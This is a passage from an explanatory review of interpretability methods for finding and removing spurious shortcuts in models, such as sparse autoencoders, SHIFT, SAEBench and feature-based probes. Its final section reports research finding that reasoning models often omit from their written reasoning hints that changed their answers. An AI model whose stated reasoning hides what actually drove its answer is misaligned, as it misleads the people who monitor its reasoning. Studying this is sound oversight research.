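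Group labels have a different weakness, since they protect only against cues that someone has recorded. Müller and Berens warn that a network may learn another shortcut once developers have dealt with the first. In the COVID-19 images, for example, rebalancing by hospital marker style might leave shoulder position as a clue. An expert's mask could exclude both cues without anyone naming them, but it would not remove a difference in contrast that also affects the lungs.

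## Finding and removing features inside language models

The corrections for X-ray models needed either an outline of the relevant area or a record of the misleading cue for each image. Both are harder to get for text. A biography can reveal someone's gender through names, pronouns and many other words, so nobody can outline the part that should count. And if every nurse in the training data is a woman, developers have no male nurses to rebalance the data with. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead tried to find the features for gender inside a language model and switch them off.

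### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. The individual numbers, or neurons, rarely have a clear meaning. One that Marks and colleagues examined responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly to words with capital letters or numerals. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole list x as a sum of features:

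x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a fixed pattern of numbers that represents one feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current word. b is a constant, and ε is whatever the features fail to capture. Training minimises

size of ε + λ × Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second pushes most of the activities to zero, much as LASSO did to the weights on genes. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as x had numbers, but usually no more than about 200 were active on any one word. The error ε still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in x.

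Training uses no labels, so the features come without names. To name one, a person reads the passages where it is most active and checks which words the model becomes less likely to write when the feature is off. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. Annotators rated interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 53, random neurons averaged 33, and the features that mattered most in the experiment on biographies averaged 82. The annotators were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to name.

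### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested their method, SHIFT, on a collection of professional biographies, using Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. They averaged the model's internal activity over each biography and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two professions apart.

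They then estimated how much each feature mattered to the classifier:

effect of feature i = error with fᵢ set to zero − ordinary error.

This left 67 features with effects large enough to inspect. The researchers read examples for each and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. For example, they kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse" and removed one that promoted "husband". In an optional last step, they retrained the logistic regression on the same biased biographies with the 55 features still off.

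The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "match with gender" is how often the classifier's output agreed with the person's gender, so 50% means the output didn't depend on gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
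| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |
| Concept bottleneck with 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |

After retraining, the classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data, but its worst-group accuracy was still about three points lower. Retraining on biased data could have restored the shortcut, but with the gender features off, the classifier had little left to learn it from. This is some of the best evidence among these cases that acting on an explanation helps, because accuracy rose on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer after people identified the features and removed them.

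The human judgements also helped. Marks and colleagues replaced them with gender labels from the balanced data, switching off the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Overall accuracy was the same, at 88.5%, but accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%, compared with 76.0% with the human choices. They also used gender labels to select the neurons in the last row, but the results were still much worse.

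The concept bottleneck is a stronger alternative to SHIFT. It relied only on comparing each biography with 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". It recovered about four fifths of the accuracy that SHIFT recovered before retraining, without anyone having to inspect features. However, it required someone to know which words suit the two professions, which is easy for nurses and professors but might be hard for a less familiar task.

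Deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well on this task. SHIFT's success is therefore weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders in particular, since much of the shortcut seems to lie in words that a person could list. The method would be more valuable for a shortcut that isn't tied to obvious words, such as a writing style specific to one hospital.

Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works even when nobody knows the unintended signal in advance. But in their experiment, the people judging the features had built the training set and knew that gender was the shortcut. They were in much the same position as the users who received a hint before looking for planted artefacts.

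Switching off a feature is like setting the asthma curve to zero in the pneumonia model, except that the list of features may be incomplete. Anything in ε has no name, so a person cannot judge it. The balanced biographies came from the same collection as the training biographies, so the test broke the link between gender and profession without changing anything else.

### A removal test with an automatic judge

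Reading 67 features takes time, and researchers who design autoencoders want to compare hundreds of them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test called spurious correlation removal. It again trains a classifier on biased data, such as male professors and female nurses. A second classifier learns to predict the spurious attribute, here gender, and software ranks the autoencoder's features by how much they contribute to that prediction. It switches off the top few and tests the profession classifier on balanced data. The score is

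(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label − accuracy before).

A score of 0 means removal recovered none of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and 1 means it recovered all of it. By this formula, SHIFT would have scored (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining.

The test uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the Amazon pairs, the spurious attribute is whether the review is positive. Karvonen and colleagues removed between 5 and 500 features and mainly reported results for 20, few enough for a person to inspect.

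SHIFT relies on a person to recognise that a feature is irrelevant, but this test gives the software the spurious attribute's name and labels for it. To learn gender separately from profession, the second classifier needs examples that don't follow the correlation between the two. A developer who had those examples could instead rebalance the training data, which worked very well on chest X-rays. The test therefore measures how well an autoencoder separates two known concepts, not whether anyone would have discovered the shortcut.

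The results in 2025 depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and specific features together, did best on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues reported a 30% to 40% advantage for such designs on this test and one other, but the advantage did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M. For most other designs, adding more features made the score worse, possibly because a concept such as gender then splits into many narrow features and removing 20 of them leaves the rest in place.

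Two 2026 papers give a clearer idea of the size of the scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and found an average score of 0.174 with 10 features removed and 0.351 with 500. So even removing 500 features recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, removed 20 features from Pythia-70M, the model used for SHIFT. They compared one large autoencoder with a set of eight smaller ones, each trained on what the previous ones had missed:

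| Professions | One large autoencoder | Eight in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.047 | 0.066 |
| Architect and journalist | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 | 0.029 |

The eight together did better on every pair, but recovered at most 7% of the lost accuracy. SHIFT had recovered 86% with the same language model, for the same two professions. The difference probably comes from where each method intervened. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders throughout the network and switched off 55 features in many places, including early layers that detect individual words. Gadgil and colleagues used the activity at a single layer, where information about gender may already be spread over many features. Their autoencoders were also trained on much less text. SHIFT's success therefore doesn't show that removing a handful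 of features from one downloaded autoencoder would eliminate the shortcut.

### Problems with the test itself

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, advises researchers to stop using the removal test. One check used artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so it was possible to construct a perfect autoencoder. With 10 features removed, this perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, better autoencoders tended to score lower (the rank correlation between score and true quality was −0.64). On Gemma-2-2B, some scores also fell during training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

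Removing a fixed number of features may explain part of this. A perfect autoencoder could represent the spurious concept in one or two features, so removing 10 or 500 would also remove useful ones. A person using SHIFT could stop after removing the irrelevant features.

The audit mainly undermines the use of the score to rank autoencoders. A score of 0.351 still means that the profession classifier became more accurate on balanced data, though this may not reflect the quality of the features. The audit also makes small improvements hard to interpret. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Aligned Training* that their training method raised removal scores on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity, and on Gemma-2-2B at most levels. Chanin estimates that two single runs with 500 removals must differ by about 0.09 for the difference to be reliable. Researchers have kept using the test, for example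 in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026).

The features are in doubt as well as the test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity fairly well without finding the features that produced it.

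Removing features has also helped with images. In *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed selected features in CLIP, the model that matched garbage trucks by their logos. This improved performance on three tests: birds on misleading backgrounds, photographs of celebrities with correlated attributes, and pictures with misleading words written on them. Suppressing features from the middle layers worked best. Researchers already knew about the shortcuts in all three tests, so the results are evidence that this method can correct known shortcuts, but not that it can find new ones.

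### Classifiers built from readable features

If an autoencoder's features are meaningful, a classifier that uses only a few of them might transfer better than one that uses the raw activity. Two teams tested this version of the restriction route in 2025. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page. They compared ordinary classifiers trained on the model's raw activity with classifiers trained on the autoencoder features that differed most between the two answers.

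Eight of the tasks also had test sets that differed from the training data, with texts translated into other languages, names spelled differently, or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activity generally did better on these than the classifier built from readable features. The readable features also gave no consistent advantage when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

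The team then investigated whether spurious features had caused the readable classifier to transfer poorly. For three of the tasks where it had done so, they took its top eight features, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the ranking put "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the highest-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for one about whether a sentence answers a question. For the third task, whether a historical figure was a politician, the researchers concluded that the classifier needed all eight features.

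These gains are modest, and the ranking model had been told how the test data would differ. A developer who doesn't know what the next dataset will look like would have to judge relevance without that help. Still, the experiment shows on a small scale that removing a feature whose name suggests it is irrelevant can improve transfer.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. A classifier that used only a few readable features did worse than an ordinary linear classifier on the model's raw activity, although the team had hoped it would be less likely to pick up minor spurious correlations. The linear classifier performed very well and needed little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders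 a lower priority.

Neither study deliberately broke a known spurious correlation, as Marks and colleagues did with gender. Most of the shifts changed the inputs but not the meaning of the label. If the ordinary classifier for harmful intent had no important shortcut, restricting it could only remove useful information. The results are good evidence against the idea that readable features transfer better in general, but weaker evidence about what happens when a strong shortcut is present.

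### Why readable features can transfer worse

The decomposition at the start of this section helps to explain the result. A linear classifier multiplies the raw activity x by a list of weights w, so its score is

w·x = Σ fᵢ(w·vᵢ) + w·b + w·ε.

The ordinary classifier therefore uses every feature, even faint ones, as well as the error ε, while a readable classifier uses only a few of the fᵢ.

Suppose a classifier for "living room" outputs yes when its score is above 1. On an English sentence, the main feature contributes 2.0, many weakly active features contribute 1.2 in total, and ε contributes 0.3, so the score is 3.5. On a French translation, the main feature contributes 0 because it responds only to the English phrase. If the other contributions stay the same, the classifier still scores 1.5 and outputs yes, whereas a classifier that uses only the main feature scores 0 and outputs no.

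By the same arithmetic, the readable classifier can transfer better if the faint features and ε it discards mostly reflect a shortcut, as the DeepMind team had hoped. The result depends on whether the discarded parts carry more useful or more misleading evidence, which nobody can learn from the names of the remaining features.

The features can also have gaps. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S, which might be active on 95% of such words and inactive on the rest because more specific features activate instead. A label such as "starts with S" would not show these exceptions. If the exceptions are more common in new data, a classifier that depends on the feature will fail on them for no visible reason.

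Another cause is the data used to train the autoencoder. Lee and colleagues cite researchers who found a feature for refusing requests by training an autoencoder on chat conversations, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. They warn that a feature connecting gender and profession, found in data where the two are correlated, might work differently where they are not. Marks and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training their autoencoders on a broad collection of text instead of the biased biographies.

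Choosing features by how well they separate the training examples can also favour a spurious correlation, as with LASSO in the cancer gene study. A readable feature name helps only if someone checks it.

### What defenders say

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept much of this evidence, but argue that the negative results mostly concern acting on concepts people already know, whereas the strength of sparse autoencoders is in revealing concepts nobody had thought of. On this view, a developer who already has labels for harmful intent should train an ordinary classifier on them. Sparse autoencoders would be more useful for finding out what else that classifier might be using, since the developer has no labels for that.

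This is a reasonable distinction, and it fits the original purpose of SHIFT better than it fits the automatic test. But claims about discovery have to be tested separately. Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoders to look for spurious correlations and faulty labels in their datasets. The features seemed promising at first, but simpler methods without an autoencoder gave similar results. A convincing test would give people a classifier with a shortcut they had not been told about, and compare those who could inspect its features with those who had only simpler tools.

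A post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, says that some future form of autoencoder might help people understand, monitor and control neural networks. It says researchers with a promising direction could reasonably pursue it, but distinguishes this from believing that current autoencoders work well. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge some successes besides SHIFT. In one, switching off features was better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when there was little labelled data.

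### Predicting behaviour before the data changes

Besides removing features, a developer might use knowledge of a model's internals to predict which rule the model will follow on new data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* offers the most direct test of this. It trained models on strings of brackets that fitted two rules equally well. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires the brackets to nest properly. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule, since it has two of each bracket but does not nest. No such string appeared in training, so a model could score perfectly on a test with strings like those in training while following either rule.

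The internal components that predicted whether a model would follow the nesting rule did not always cause it to do so. In one version of the experiment, disabling them did not change the model's behaviour on unfamiliar strings. The researchers suggest that some components may be remnants of rules the models used earlier in training.

Removing a component that reliably warns of a shortcut may not affect the shortcut itself, so a developer may be able to detect the problem without being able to correct it this way. Researchers also needed a large group of models to learn which components were informative. A hospital or company with one model would need to know that the same warning sign applies to it, and going from small models trained on brackets to a large language model is a very big step.

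Lee and colleagues hope that interpretation can do this kind of work. Their example is natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On popular datasets, models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. Researchers discovered this through manual experiments and then built harder test sets. A method that could find such a shortcut by examining the model would let developers fix it before anyone had written the test.

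They also describe three problems with current methods. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours, the same change can have different effects on similar inputs, and several features can appear to control the same behaviour. Each problem makes an interpretation hard to disprove. SHIFT's claim could be disproved, because the balanced biographies would have exposed a bad choice of features. Anyone removing features from a deployed model would need a comparable test, and therefore some data in which the suspected shortcut fails.

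### Hints that written reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can read an explanation without using an autoencoder. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR reported a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. A shortcut such as a person's gender needs no such working, so a model could rely on it without writing it down.
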